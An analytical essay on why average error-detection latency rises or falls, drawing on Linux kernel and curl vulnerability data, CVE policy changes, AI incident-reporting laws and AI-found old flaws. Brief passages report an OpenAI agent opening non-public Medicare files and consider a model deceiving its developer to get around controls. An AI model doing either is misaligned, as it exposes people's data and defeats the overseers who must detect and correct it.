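In 2010, Jonathan Corbet, editor of the Linux developer news site LWN, counted 80 kernel vulnerabilities published so far that year and told a prominent kernel developer that he found the number discouragingly high, according to the opening of his article, reprinted in Linux Today's *Kernel vulnerabilities*. The developer answered that most of them were old holes that new static analysis tools (programs that examine code without running it) were uncovering. On this view, developers were fixing security problems faster than they were creating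 them.

Corbet's readers were sceptical. In *Kernel vulnerabilities*, martinfick (2010) asked whether the shortage of recent holes simply meant that nobody had found them yet, and bfields (2010) rephrased this as a sample biased towards older bugs. Another reader, in LWN's *Comments on "Kernel vulnerabilities"*, imagined a very common kind of hole that takes at least ten years to find. The reader thought this unlikely but consistent with Corbet's data, which would look the same even if new holes were multiplying as the kernel grew.

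Others doubted that new tools were responsible. One pointed out that a single researcher had found another 12 vulnerabilities in a few days with grep, a basic text-search command. Perhaps the best suggestion was to take one old version of the kernel and record when people reported each vulnerability that affected it. Ozment and Schechter had already done much the same for OpenBSD.

Alexopoulos and colleagues compare the optimistic explanation with a pessimistic one, in which programmers introduce vulnerabilities at least as fast as they fix them, and the age of fixed vulnerabilities rises because the codebase is ageing. They favour the pessimistic explanation. They argue that if new vulnerabilities were becoming scarce, the distribution of lifetimes would gradually change shape, but it remained exponential while its mean increased.

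The argument fails if the number of new vulnerabilities falls by the same percentage every year. In that case, *g* is negative, and the ages of the vulnerabilities that people find still follow the curve e^(−(*h*+*m*+*g*)*a*), which is exponential with a higher mean. The researchers observed this same pattern.

An increase of 43 days a year for ten years would raise a mean of 3.5 years to about 4.7 years. A moderate decline in new vulnerabilities could eventually produce that increase by itself, if their number went from holding steady to shrinking by 7% a year.

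The curve's unchanged shape is evidence against a sudden collapse in new vulnerabilities, because a collapse would leave noticeably few young ones. A gradual decline would at most bend the curve slightly while the distribution of ages adjusted. That bend would be hard to see in these data, where individual estimates are often wrong by years. The fitted curves also cover all fixes up to 2013, 2015, 2017 and 2020, so each later sample includes the earlier ones, which would smooth out a change.

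An exponential curve has only one parameter, here the sum *h* + *m* + *g*, so its shape can't show which of the three has fallen. Fewer new errors, longer-lived code and worse checking would all stretch the curve in the same way.

The other evidence supports part of each explanation. The link with code age fits the pessimistic one. The falling number of reports in OpenBSD suggests that old holes run out, as the optimists think, but new OpenBSD code is not clearly safer. Developers may well be fixing holes in aging code while adding new ones about as fast as before. In that case latency would rise even though neither developers nor the people who check their work had changed.

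### How complexity delays discovery

Many errors do nothing until particular conditions arise. Suppose that the conditions for an error arise *r* times a year and that people recognise the error on a share *p* of those occasions. Then

*h* = *r* × *p*

If the conditions arise twice a year and people recognise the error one time in four, *h* is 0.5 and the mean wait is two years. If the conditions arise once every two years, *h* falls to 0.125 and the mean wait rises to eight years, even though people are just as likely to recognise the error when they arise.

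In Qu's data on the Linux kernel, race conditions lasted 5.1 years on average, compared with 2.2 years for null dereferences. A race condition, in which the result depends on which of two simultaneous activities reaches a given point first, may appear only with timing that occurs once in a million runs. A null dereference, in which a program uses a memory address that points to nothing, often crashes the program as soon as it happens.

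Rarity is only part of the explanation. Deadlocks also arise from simultaneous activities, typically when two of them wait for each other forever, yet they lasted only 2.2 years on average. This is probably because a deadlock stops part of the system and people notice, so *p* in the formula is close to 1 even though *r* may be low.

One of Qu's cases had both a low *r* and a low *p*. In August 2006, a programmer fixing a deadlock in the code that tracks network connections accidentally stopped the kernel from releasing some of its memory. The fault had no immediate effect. To reproduce it, someone had to run a particular test repeatedly for about twenty minutes while the machine was short of memory. Programmers did not fix it until August 2025.

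Qu sorted bugs by keywords in the programmers' descriptions, so her categories are rough. A more careful study, *A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller difference in the same direction. It examined 200 bugs that appear only when simultaneous activities interact in a particular order. The 104 that could be dated had lasted 1,258 days on average, 1.6 times the 765-day average for kernel bugs of all types. Qu's race conditions lasted 2.4 times as long as her average bug. The difference is smaller in the 2026 study partly because about a quarter of its 200 bugs were deadlocks, which Qu counts separately.

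Gong and colleagues also show why people find these bugs late. More than a quarter (27.5%) appear only after a specific interrupt, a signal that makes the processor pause its current work to handle something else. The main automated testing service can't trigger 45% of the bugs because its virtual machines lack the necessary hardware. Only 7.5% of the reports came with a way to reproduce the bug. Almost all of the bugs (98.5%) need no more than two parallel threads, so the difficulty seems to come more from unusual conditions than from the number of threads.

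A second kind of complexity is delay, because people can judge some work only by its results, which may take years. If a city adopts a plan to keep ten-year-olds from later dropping out of school, nobody can be sure the plan was wrong until those children are teenagers. When an error can't show for the first *d* years, the mean age at discovery becomes *d* + 1/(*h* + *m*). The share of errors ever found is multiplied by e^(−*md*), because some artifacts go out of use before their results arrive. With *h* = 0.5, *m* = 0.1 and a delay of three years, the mean rises from 1.67 years to 4.67 and the share found falls from 83% to 62%.

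In a milder example from software, Qu describes errors that leak a little memory at a time, which people may notice only months later, when a long-running machine runs out. People find no delayed errors until the work's results come in, and then find them at an ordinary rate, whereas weaker checking lowers the discovery rate at every age. A company's records contain no delayed errors at first, so its average detection time would rise as soon as the first ones appeared.

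The average can also rise because the mix of errors shifts towards hard ones (a composition effect), which can happen when checking before release improves. Suppose that 90 null dereferences and 10 race conditions escape review each year, with Qu's average lifetimes. Their overall mean lifetime is about 2.5 years. If a new automatic check then stops 60 of the null dereferences before release, only 40 errors escape, but their mean lifetime is 2.9 years. Latency has risen even though fewer errors escape and checking after release is no worse.

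Where an error occurs can affect how long it goes undetected as much as what kind of error it is. In Qu's data, bugs in the code for CAN bus, a network used mainly in vehicles, lasted 4.2 years on average, three times as long as those in the graphics code. She thinks niche code gets less testing. If a company moved its AI systems from popular products to obscure ones, detection latency might therefore rise because there were fewer users and testers, and the rise could be mistaken for an effect of more complex work.

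Alexopoulos and colleagues doubt that some kinds of vulnerability are harder to find than others. They sorted vulnerabilities into six broad types and found significant differences in lifetime when they combined all projects, but none within Linux, Chromium or Firefox. Coding mistakes such as infinite loops and division by zero had the longest mean lifetime overall, at 1,761 days, but the shortest in Firefox, at 715 days. Some types were more common in projects where every type lasts a long time, so comparing types without separating the projects would have made a difference between projects look like a difference in difficulty.

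Their result contradicts the kernel studies less than it seems to. They included only flaws in the public list of known vulnerabilities, and none of the 200 concurrency bugs that Gong and colleagues examined is on it. Their six types are also very broad. Even so, concurrency flaws had the longest average lifetime of the six in Linux (1,905 days, against 1,535 for the shortest), although the difference was not statistically significant. The flaws people register as vulnerabilities may be about equally hard to find within a project, but the evidence from Qu and from Gong and colleagues shows that this isn't true of errors in general.

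### When complexity is itself a loss of control

A rise in detection latency caused by harder work is still relative erosion. The reviewers may not be at fault, but that doesn't make the people who depend on the work any safer.

A company's options depend on where the complexity comes from. Some of it comes from the task itself. An operating system, for example, has to respond to interrupts and run on many kinds of hardware, so anyone who writes one, human or AI, will produce code with errors that appear only under rare conditions. Other complexity comes from how the author did the work.

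One of the deadlocks that Gong and colleagues describe is a likely example. Some USB code took a lock, which keeps other activities away from shared data, and then made a chain of calls that ended in an attempt to take the same lock again. One of those calls was indirect, meaning that the program chooses which function to call only as it runs. Only one of the many possible functions caused the deadlock, so a reviewer reading the code in order could easily miss the problem. A more direct design might have made the mistake obvious.

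None of these studies compares AI-written code with human-written code, so they can't show whether AI adds complexity that a task doesn't need. A company could test this by randomly assigning the same tasks to people and AI systems, planting the same kinds of errors in the finished programs, and giving the programs to the same reviewers with the same amount of time. The assignment needs to be random because if managers gave AI the largest jobs, its work would be harder to check however clearly it was written.

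Suppose that reviewers find 60% of the planted errors in programs for the company's older, simpler tasks. On today's tasks, they find 30% in programs written by people and 20% in programs written by AI. Of the 40-percentage-point drop, 30 points are due to the tasks and 10 to the way the AI did them. If reviewers found the same low share of the errors in both sets of new programs, the complexity would come entirely from the tasks, to the extent that human authors are a fair guide to how simple the work could be.

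Human-written programs may not show how much complexity a task needs, because people also write needlessly complicated programs. Another test is to have someone simplify an AI-written program as much as possible without changing its behaviour. If reviewers then find more of the planted errors, some of the original complexity was unnecessary. If they don't, the result is less conclusive, since a better programmer might have found a simpler version.

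Even when complexity is inherent in a task, AI may be the reason a company took the task on. A company with capable AI systems can take on projects that it would never have given to its own staff. The random comparison would then correctly show that all of the difficulty comes from the projects, not from the reviewers or the AI's way of working. But the company would still have chosen work that its reviewers can't check. Clearer code would not help much, so the company would have to break the projects into parts that people can check, or turn down some projects.

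## Changes in what is reported and when the clock stops

A new reporting rule can shift average latency by a year or more because it changes which errors an organisation records or which date it counts as the end of the delay.

### Wider scope

Suppose a company records 100 errors a year, which its staff find after one year on average. A new rule makes it record another 100 of a kind it used to leave out, and staff find those after three years. The mean doubles to two years, although staff find both kinds exactly as fast as before. If the newly reportable errors make up a share *s* of the records, the mean moves by

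*s* × (mean age of the new kind − mean age of the old kind)

which here is 0.5 × (3 − 1), or one year. If people find the new kind faster than the old, the same rule lowers the average.

The Linux kernel project made a change of this sort on 13 February 2024, when it began assigning its own CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers, which identify publicly known vulnerabilities. Outside organisations had assigned the kernel's numbers until then. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs*, almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, often in ways that nobody can see when the bug is fixed, so the project's CVE team gives a number to "any bugfix that they identify".

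TuxCare, which sells Linux security support, reported 1,005 kernel CVEs from 2006 to 2018 and 2,039 in the three and a half months after the change (*A Look at 3 Months of Linux Kernel CVEs*, 2024). According to LWN's *Kroah-Hartman* (2025), the project went from issuing no CVEs to being the third-largest issuer in 2024 and the largest in 2025.

The policy covers many more bugs than before, but far from all of them. TuxCare took it to mean that every bug fix would get a number. Jones (2024), a member of the three-person team that assigned the numbers, disagrees in *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned*. All three members read and voted on every change that went into the stable kernel. A change with three votes got a number, and one with two votes got a second review. They assigned 863 numbers across 16,514 changes, about 5%. Jones writes that a repair to a broken LED driver would never qualify.

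Infosecurity Magazine's *New Linux Vulnerabilities Surge 967% in a Year* reports a security vendor's count of 3,329 Linux vulnerabilities for 2024, which implies about 312 the year before. Someone who saw only these totals could easily have blamed the programmers rather than the kernel's new numbering. Gamblin counted 40,009 CVEs of all kinds worldwide in 2024, up 38.83%, or about 11,200, from 2023. If the two counts are roughly comparable despite coming from different sources, Linux alone supplied about 27% of that increase. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, had its yearly CVE count reach 4,272 after several fairly stable years, and it also pointed to the kernel's new numbering.

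The effect on latency is less clear. Cook's average latency for kernel security flaws was about five years, while Qu's for bugs of every kind was about two. If the bugs newly given CVE numbers resemble ordinary ones, the wider scope should have lowered the average age of kernel CVEs, and an analyst might conclude that checking had improved.

For the kernel, it would be difficult to correct for the change by following only the flaws that would have received a CVE number under the old practice. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,464 CVEs issued since the change. Only 58% have severity scores, and those scores follow nearly the same template, so they would be little help in separating serious flaws from the rest. Somebody would have to read each flaw and apply the old standard, which nobody wrote down.

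### A different end date

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Discovery therefore came after 44 to 74 days, depending on the day in August, and notification came after 84 days. If a register switched from using the discovery date to using the notification date, the latency it recorded for this case would rise by 10 to 40 days.

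With software, the choice can matter much more, because one flaw may have several repair dates. Kernel developers maintain several long-term versions at once and have to repair each separately. Przymus and colleagues measured the time from the change that introduced a flaw to its repair in each of six versions, so one flaw could enter their data up to six times. The median was 1,112 days in version 6.12, the newest, and 2,677 days in version 5.4, the oldest. An organisation that switched its reporting from one of these versions to the other would shift its median by more than four years.

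They conclude that developers repair newer kernels sooner. Some of this gap, and possibly most of it, comes from the kernels' release dates. Version 5.4 came out in November 2019, and most of its flaws are at least that old. If one of those flaws was repaired in late 2025, it had existed for about six years or more, even if somebody had found it only the day before. Version 6.12 came out five years after 5.4 and can contain much younger flaws.

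Some projects also delay their announcements. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, publish vulnerabilities together with the next release. Stenberg (2026), who leads the project, reports in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that 22 are waiting for a release on 14 October. Stenberg had planned that release for the end of the month, but the maintainers brought it forward because of one severe flaw. The other 21 will therefore become public about two weeks sooner than planned, which will slightly shorten their latency in any figure measured to publication.

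If a project confirms vulnerabilities at a steady pace and publishes them in releases every 56 days, the average wait from confirmation to publication is 28 days. Lengthening the cycle to 70 days adds a week to the average wait. That hardly matters for flaws that are several years old, such as the one from 1999 that curl's maintainers published in 2022. It would matter a great deal for an AI company that usually catches defects within days.

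### Look-back reviews

A look-back review, which is a deliberate search through old work or records, adds many old errors to the data at once. Suppose staff normally find 100 errors a year with a mean age of two years, and a one-off review adds 50 with a mean age of six. The mean age for that year rises to 3.3 years. The next year it returns to two, or a little less if the review has removed old errors that staff would otherwise have found later.

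Some of the kernel's new numbers came from a look-back. When an organisation assigns a CVE number, it normally puts the current year in it. TuxCare noticed that many of the numbers issued in early 2024 carried earlier years, which seemed to follow the date of the repair:

| Year in the number | CVEs issued, 13 February to 31 May 2024 |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 3 |
| 2020 | 14 |
| 2021 | 664 |
| 2022 | 75 |
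| 2023 | 403 |
| 2024 | 880 |

Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer on the numbering team, explained in May 2024 that the team was using an older database to fill in everything from before 2023 (Greg KH, 2024, *Re: CVEs issued by the Linux kernel CNA*). The four earliest years account for 756 CVE numbers, or 37% of the total, so more than a third of the jump in TuxCare's count came from old repairs rather than current work.

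Programmers had found and fixed these bugs years before. An analyst who treated the CVE number's publication date as the discovery date would add about two and three-quarter years to the age of each of the 664 bugs repaired in 2021. The delays for bugs repaired before 2023 would raise the mean age across all 2,039 CVEs by about a year. Przymus and colleagues avoid this error by using the repair dates.

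When a publisher re-examines its recent papers, the average time to retraction may not change. Hindawi, a publisher of open-access journals, retracted more than 8,000 papers in 2023 after finding that fraudsters had corrupted peer review on a large scale. In rheumatology, Vettori and Iudici count 105 retractions that year, 74 of them Hindawi's, yet the median time to retraction barely changed from the decade before. Hindawi had concentrated on papers from the previous few years, which were about as old as the papers journals usually retract. In nursing, the 2023 retractions lowered the average.

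In 2026, Anthropic and Google both disclosed incidents that had occurred months earlier during tests of their AI models. The delay has at least two possible causes. Staff may have discovered the incidents only when they reviewed old test records, in which case detection latency was long and the timing of the review explains why the disclosures came together. Detection latency was short if staff noticed each incident immediately and the company announced it later. A register that lists only the test and announcement dates does not show which happened.

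### Queues

Reports often wait before anyone deals with them. The average wait follows from Little's law, a result that the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961:

average wait = backlog ÷ number handled per month

If 600 reports are waiting and a team handles 50 a month, a report waits 12 months on average. By Little's law, this holds for long-run averages whatever order the team works in, provided the backlog is stable. If the team takes reports in order of arrival, the same calculation gives the wait for a report that arrives today. If outside researchers find a company's errors after two years on average, but the company counts an error as detected only when its team confirms it, this queue raises the measured latency to three years.

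A queue can also produce a steady trend. If 60 reports arrive each month and the team still handles only 50, a 20% excess, the backlog grows by 10 a month and the wait lengthens by a fifth of a month every month. That adds about 73 days to the wait each year, more than the yearly increase of 43 days that Alexopoulos and colleagues found in vulnerability lifetimes.

Schaumann (2026), in *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, counted 432 CVEs published between the morning of 19 July 2026 and the afternoon of the 20th, compared with a little over 40 earlier in the month. Greg KH (2026), in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, replied that they had all been pending for weeks. Six straight weeks of conferences and holidays had put him far behind with his reviews, and he caught up on a Sunday. The project had already repaired the bugs, so the backlog delayed only their CVE numbers. Even a six-week delay would be about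 2% of the 1,976-day median that Przymus and colleagues report for repairs, so the batch would barely change the average age despite the spike in July's count.

The curl project closed its queue for vulnerability reports from 1 July until the morning of 3 August 2026, except to customers with paid support, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*. The maintainers had been under heavy pressure for about four months. In one week in June, the number of vulnerabilities waiting for the next release rose from 13 to 18, according to Stenberg (2026) in *Daniel's week, June 12, 2026*. The maintainers also postponed the following release by two weeks to leave time for the backlog.

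A flaw that an outsider found during the pause had to wait up to 33 days, or about 17 on average if such finds were spread evenly. The maintainers expected a large number of submissions in August, but Stenberg (2026), in *Daniel's week, August 8, 2026*, reports only seven in the first week, of which they had confirmed one low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg (2026) recalls in *What the bliss taught us* that only one person seems to have written to him privately in July despite the notice, and that he ignored the message.

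Seven reports are too few to suggest that many people had been saving up their findings. Perhaps people had found little, or perhaps they stopped looking at curl once they knew nobody would read a report. If they stopped looking, the pause lowered the discovery rate *h* for a month, and some errors will come to light later than they otherwise would have. The other security teams Stenberg belongs to took no break, and their flood of reports had hardly slowed, so a general lull in July is unlikely.

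Some queues delay the checking itself. The kernel's July backlog was administrative because people had already found and repaired the bugs. But an AI company might have software that flags suspicious outputs and a team that reads them. If 600 flagged outputs are waiting, nobody yet knows which contain errors. Those errors are still effectively latent, and a team that has fallen behind in this way has suffered relative erosion. An analyst therefore needs to know whether the queue forms before or after a person recognises the error.

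### AI incident-reporting duties

Several new laws require AI developers to report serious incidents, and as of October 2026 only some of these duties apply:

| Law | Deadline | Deadline runs from | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | No fixed starting point | Since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider becoming aware | From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
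| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determining that an incident has occurred | From January 2027 |

The three fixed deadlines start only once somebody knows about the incident. They should shorten the time from discovery to report, and so reduce any latency figure that runs to the report date, but they can't directly shorten the time before discovery. In the Medicare case, an instant report in August would have cut the 84 days only to between 44 and 74.

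The definitions probably have the opposite effect. In the EU, serious incidents include deaths and disrupted power supplies, which people notice quickly, but also breaches of fundamental rights. A hiring system that discriminates may run for years before anyone compares enough of its decisions to notice. Once the reporting duty covers high-risk systems, such cases will enter the records and raise the average time to discovery. This will happen in two steps, because the duty will cover systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2028, eight months after the others.

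California's list of reportable incidents is much narrower. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has become real. The main exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Such deception delays its own discovery, so the few cases developers report are likely to have begun long before they were found. One or two of them could change the yearly average detection latency by months. Outsiders may not see the dates, because the state's yearly summaries, which begin in 2027, will contain only anonymised and aggregated information.

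New York has the shortest fixed deadline that applies generally, so it should do the most to shorten the time from discovery to report. But its clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to delay that determination. If the developer then records the later date as the date of discovery, the time to discovery rises by as much as the time to report falls, and only the total time from incident to report would show that nothing had changed.

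All of these laws could also prompt look-back reviews. A company that becomes subject to a duty in January may well search its old logs soon afterwards, and the first year's figures would then include several years of old incidents.

The effect of reporting rules depends on how well people follow them. Before curl's maintainers began their pause, the organisation that oversees CVE numbering told them that its rules required a response within 72 hours for some critical vulnerabilities. Stenberg replied that curl could ignore those too, and that in the worst case the organisation above curl in the numbering system could issue an emergency number. Nobody needed one, but if somebody had reported a critical flaw, the records would have shown either a month's delay or a number assigned by someone else.

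### Estimating how much of a rise a rule explains

A Danish study of autism shows how epidemiologists can separate the effects of new diagnostic and reporting rules from real changes in disease. In *Explaining the Increase in the Prevalence of Autism Spectrum Disorders*, Hansen, Schendel and Parner (2015) examined why so many more Danish children had a recorded diagnosis than before. Danish psychiatrists had adopted new diagnostic criteria in 1994, and from 1995 the national registers included outpatients as well as patients admitted to hospital.

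The researchers followed all 677,915 children born in Denmark from 1980 to 1991 until a diagnosis, death, emigration or the end of 2011. When the rules changed, the children ranged in age from about three to about 14, so the researchers could compare children of the same age under the old and new rules. They used a Cox model, which estimates how much a factor multiplies the rate of an event at each age, and treated each new rule as a factor that began on the date the rule took effect.

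They estimated that the new criteria alone could explain 33% of the increase in recorded autism, the outpatient records alone 42%, and the two together 60%. The joint figure is less than the sum because the changes came only a year apart and partly account for the same additional diagnoses. Its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 33% to 87%. The estimates may also include the effects of anything else that changed in Denmark at the same time, such as greater awareness among parents.

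The same method can be applied to errors, except that nobody knows how many latent errors a program contains, whereas the number of children in Denmark is known. Introduction cohorts get around this problem. Suppose people record 20 errors from the 2022 cohort in the three months before a new rule takes effect and 30 in the three months after. No new errors can have joined that cohort in between, and the number still latent has fallen slightly. Unless people began to search harder at the same time, the rule accounts for at least ten of the 30.

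The analyst can do the same for cohorts of other ages to find how much the rule raised the number of recorded errors at each age. The analyst can then scale the later records down by those amounts to get the average latency that the old rule would have produced. If the average latency rose from 1.5 years to 2.5 and the adjusted figure is 1.8, the rule explains 0.7 years of the one-year rise, or 70%. A comparison with similar records that the rule did not affect would make the estimate more reliable.

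If each record lists the type of error, the analyst can more simply leave out the newly reportable types and recalculate the average. Keeping a second set of figures under the old definition for a year or two after any change takes little effort and avoids most of this work.

### When a rule change cannot be the cause

A rule can't explain a rise that began before it, unless someone has since rewritten the older records. The vulnerability lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied were already rising in data that end years before the kernel's new policy of 2024, and they published before it too, so the policy did not contribute to that rise. An analyst who downloads kernel data today can't rule out the policy as easily, because the 664 numbers that carry the year 2021 all date from 2024 or later and could make it look as if something had changed in 2021. Late use of the "Fixes:" tag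 distorted old cohorts in a similar way.

The size of a rise can also rule out a change of scope as the main cause. If the newly reportable errors make up 10% of the records and take three years longer to find than the others, they add 0.3 years to the average, so most of a one-year rise must have another cause. If the average for the old kinds of error has risen as much as the overall average, the wider scope explains none of the rise.

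Different rules affect different intervals. Neither a new deadline for telling a regulator nor a queue for publication can lengthen the time between an error and its discovery, as long as the organisation records the date of discovery the same way as before.

A rule that has stayed the same can't by itself explain a new rise. For example, each Linux kernel release through version 6.19 fixed about 500 CVEs. The number has been above 1,000 since version 7.0 and is now close to 2,000, according to *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026). But the key sentence in the kernel's CVE policy, about "any bugfix", is the same today as in a February 2024 draft, *PATCH v3 Documentation*.

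Reviewers could apply the same wording more generously than before. The decision depends on a few reviewers' votes, and Jones mentions that one of them was training a machine-learning model to spot cases that are hard to see. One could test for this by giving the team a sample of undated changes from 2024 and counting how many would get a number now. If the share were still about 5%, a more generous reading of the policy would not explain the increase.

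## Better tools that find old errors

A new tool can raise average latency because many of the errors it finds were already old when it was introduced. In that case, the rise means that checking has improved, though a worried reader would conclude the opposite. A look-back review also adds old errors to the records, but its effect mostly ends within a year, whereas a new tool can affect the average for a decade and leave it slightly higher permanently.

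### A stock of errors that nobody could find

Suppose a company makes 100 errors a year. Its staff find 80 of them after an average of one year, and no existing method can find the other 20. Those 20 remain in the company's programs unrecorded, so the mean recorded latency is 1.0 year.

After 20 years the company has accumulated 400 of these hard errors, with a mean age of 10 years. It then buys a tool that finds them at *h* = 0.5. The tool starts by finding hard errors at a rate of 0.5 × 400, or 200 a year, and the mean age of all the errors found jumps to

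(80 × 1 + 200 × 10) / 280 = 7.4 years

The surge fades as the tool works through the old errors:

| Time since the tool arrived | Errors found per year | Mean age of errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 1.0 year |
| Just after | 280 | 7.4 years |
| 2 years | 166 | 5.9 years |
| 5 years | 115 | 3.1 years |
| 10 years | 101 | 1.4 years |
| Long run | 100 | 1.2 years |

The average never returns to 1.0, because in the long run the company finds 80 ordinary errors a year at a mean age of one year and 20 hard errors at a mean age of two, which gives an average of 1.2 years. The company's programs always contained hard errors, but these didn't count towards the average until somebody could find them. An analyst who compared the records from just before the tool with those from twenty years later would find latency 20% higher, even though the number of undetected errors in the programs had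 fallen from 480 to 120.

The size of the surge depends on how long the stock has been building up. If the tool had arrived after five years instead of 20, the average would have jumped only to about 1.6 years. Most AI-written work is less than five years old, so a better tool for checking it should cause a much smaller surge than the ones people now see in old software.

Latent errors in a software release can be counted only after they are found. *A curl mountain movie* (2026) reports that curl 7.34.0 contained 101 of the 206 curl vulnerabilities known by the end of June 2026. The developers presumably knew of few or none of those 101 when they released it.

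### Did fuzzing cause a surge in Linux?

Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Open-source projects began using modern fuzzers widely around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected this to produce the pattern in the table. Fuzzers would find some very old bugs, which would briefly raise the average lifetime. With those gone, continuous fuzzing would catch new bugs soon after programmers introduced them, and the average would drop considerably.

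To test this, they divided Linux vulnerabilities into memory errors, which are the natural targets of fuzzing, and all others, then compared the average lifetimes of the two groups by year of repair from 2011 to 2020. If the prediction were right, the average lifetime of memory errors should have surged and then declined, while that of the others continued its earlier trend. The two groups followed much the same trend, and neither showed a surge and decline.

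The researchers suggest that the surge may not be over. Of the five longest-lived vulnerabilities whose origins they knew, four were memory errors in Linux that had each lasted about 5,000 days. Fuzzing had uncovered two of those four, both in the kernel's USB drivers. One researcher had reported a batch of USB flaws in 2017 and another in 2019, after resuming the work. A different team, using a new method, found still more old bugs in versions of the kernel that people had already fuzzed extensively.

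Their second explanation is that the data leave out most of the bugs that fuzzers find. The kernel's main fuzzer, syzkaller, had led to more than 3,000 repairs, but most of those bugs never received a CVE number, in some cases because programmers fixed them before the next release. Bugs fixed that early are young, so without them the predicted decline would be hard to see even if it had happened.

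The comparison is also fairly weak statistically. The study linked 1,473 Linux vulnerabilities to their repairs, which is at most about 150 a year over the ten years. If half were memory errors, chance alone could make the two groups' averages differ by about a year and a half in any given year. The second group isn't a clean comparison either, because the same kind of testing also finds concurrency bugs. The result is decent evidence against a large, short surge in Linux, but a small or drawn-out one could easily have gone unnoticed.

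Even when a project clearly improves, it can be hard to tell whether a tool was responsible. Version 7.51.0 of curl, released in 2016, contained eleven fewer of the now-known vulnerabilities than the previous version. According to *A curl mountain movie*, this was the first release after a security audit, but nothing else about the code or the way of working explains the drop, and curl did not join a public fuzzing service until July 2017.

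### Falling age as a sign that the bugs are running out

Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, has proposed using the second half of the pattern as a signal. In spring 2026, AI tools were finding security flaws so fast that people kept asking him how long it could go on, and at the end of April he wrote about whether curl might be approaching zero bugs (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week, May 8, 2026*). He suggested tracking how old vulnerabilities are when they are found. If the tools can find nearly everything, they will soon run out of old flaws and find only those that programmers have just introduced.

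The age had not fallen when he made the proposal, and it has hardly fallen since. Stenberg (2026), in *Daniel's week, June 26, 2026*, repeats that a serious drop in the median age of new reports could be a sign that the flood is nearing its end, and says that this has not happened yet. Earlier figures come from *fixed vulnerabilities were once created* (2021) and *A twenty-five years old curl bug* (2024):

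| Date | Average age | Median age |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Over 2,700 days (7.4 years) | Not given |
| December 2024 | Not given | 2,583 days (7.1 years) |
| May 2026 | 8 years | 7 years |
| June 2026 | Over 8 years | Over 6 years |

The median fell slightly in June, when the project published 18 vulnerabilities at once. *more views on curl vulnerabilities* describes an earlier fall, from about seven years to about six, and says it may be a temporary blip. It seems to have been, since the median was back at seven years by May 2026.

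The dates behind these figures are unusually reliable because Stenberg traces every confirmed vulnerability through the code's history to the exact change that introduced it. Alexopoulos and colleagues had to estimate most of their dates.

However, the figures cover every vulnerability ever reported in curl, so new reports barely change them. If all 18 of the June vulnerabilities had been brand new, the all-time average would have dropped only from 8 years to about 7.3. Stenberg's signal would show up much sooner in the ages of vulnerabilities grouped by the year they were reported.

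A project that was running out of bugs should also eventually have fewer to fix. curl's *Project status dashboard* shows that the project's bug fixes rose from an average of 5.4 a day in the year to September 2025 to 6.6 a day in the year to January 2026.

If the average age of newly reported flaws does fall sharply one day, it would mean that current tools had used up most of the old flaws they can find, which is less than Stenberg hopes for. In the example above, staff were finding errors at a mean age of one year while the company's programs held 400 errors that no method could find. The errors being found can therefore be young even when many old ones remain. A burst of new mistakes would also lower the average age.

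Changes in what counts as a vulnerability can also affect the signal. *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the curl maintainers have decided to gradually raise the threshold for the lowest severity level, so some flaws they would once have published as vulnerabilities are now treated as ordinary bugs.

### Old flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview

The best-known discoveries of old flaws in 2026 come from Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic announced in April and gave only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report flaws in two operating systems, OpenBSD (27 years old) and FreeBSD (17 years old), and in FFmpeg (16 years old), which many services use to process video. They add that many of the other flaws the model found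 were ten or twenty years old.

The FFmpeg flaw is an example of a hard error. FFmpeg is among the most thoroughly fuzzed programs in the world, yet every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed the flaw. Normal video never comes close to triggering it, and random inputs are very unlikely to. A model that reads the code can find such a flaw by reasoning about what would break the code. *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster* (2026) describes how an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, used this approach in February to find serious flaws, some of them decades old, in heavily fuzzed code.

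The flaw's age also depends on the starting date. A programmer made the underlying mistake in 2003, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when somebody reworked the surrounding code. Counting from the original mistake would make the flaw 23 years old instead of 16.

These cases show that some very old errors went undetected until a better tool was available, but they are poor evidence of the typical age of the errors it finds. Anthropic says that the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws and presents the OpenBSD flaw as one of three examples. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) fairly calls the headline cases "anecdotes". People choose such examples partly because they are old. Carlini and colleagues also had few to choose from, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, and describing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers.

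The choice of programs to search also affects the age of the flaws found. The team had the model search old, widely used programs in which, they said, people had already found almost all the trivial bugs. The flaws that remain in such code can be old, so a complete list of the model's finds would probably show a high average age. The same model might find much younger flaws in a program written last year.

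### Ages of AI-found flaws as a whole

Anthropic's account gives no age distribution for the thousands of flaws. According to The Next Web, a researcher named Garrity has kept a public record of AI-found vulnerabilities since April 2026. That record might help establish the flaws' ages, but somebody would still have to trace each flaw to the change that introduced it, as Stenberg does for curl.

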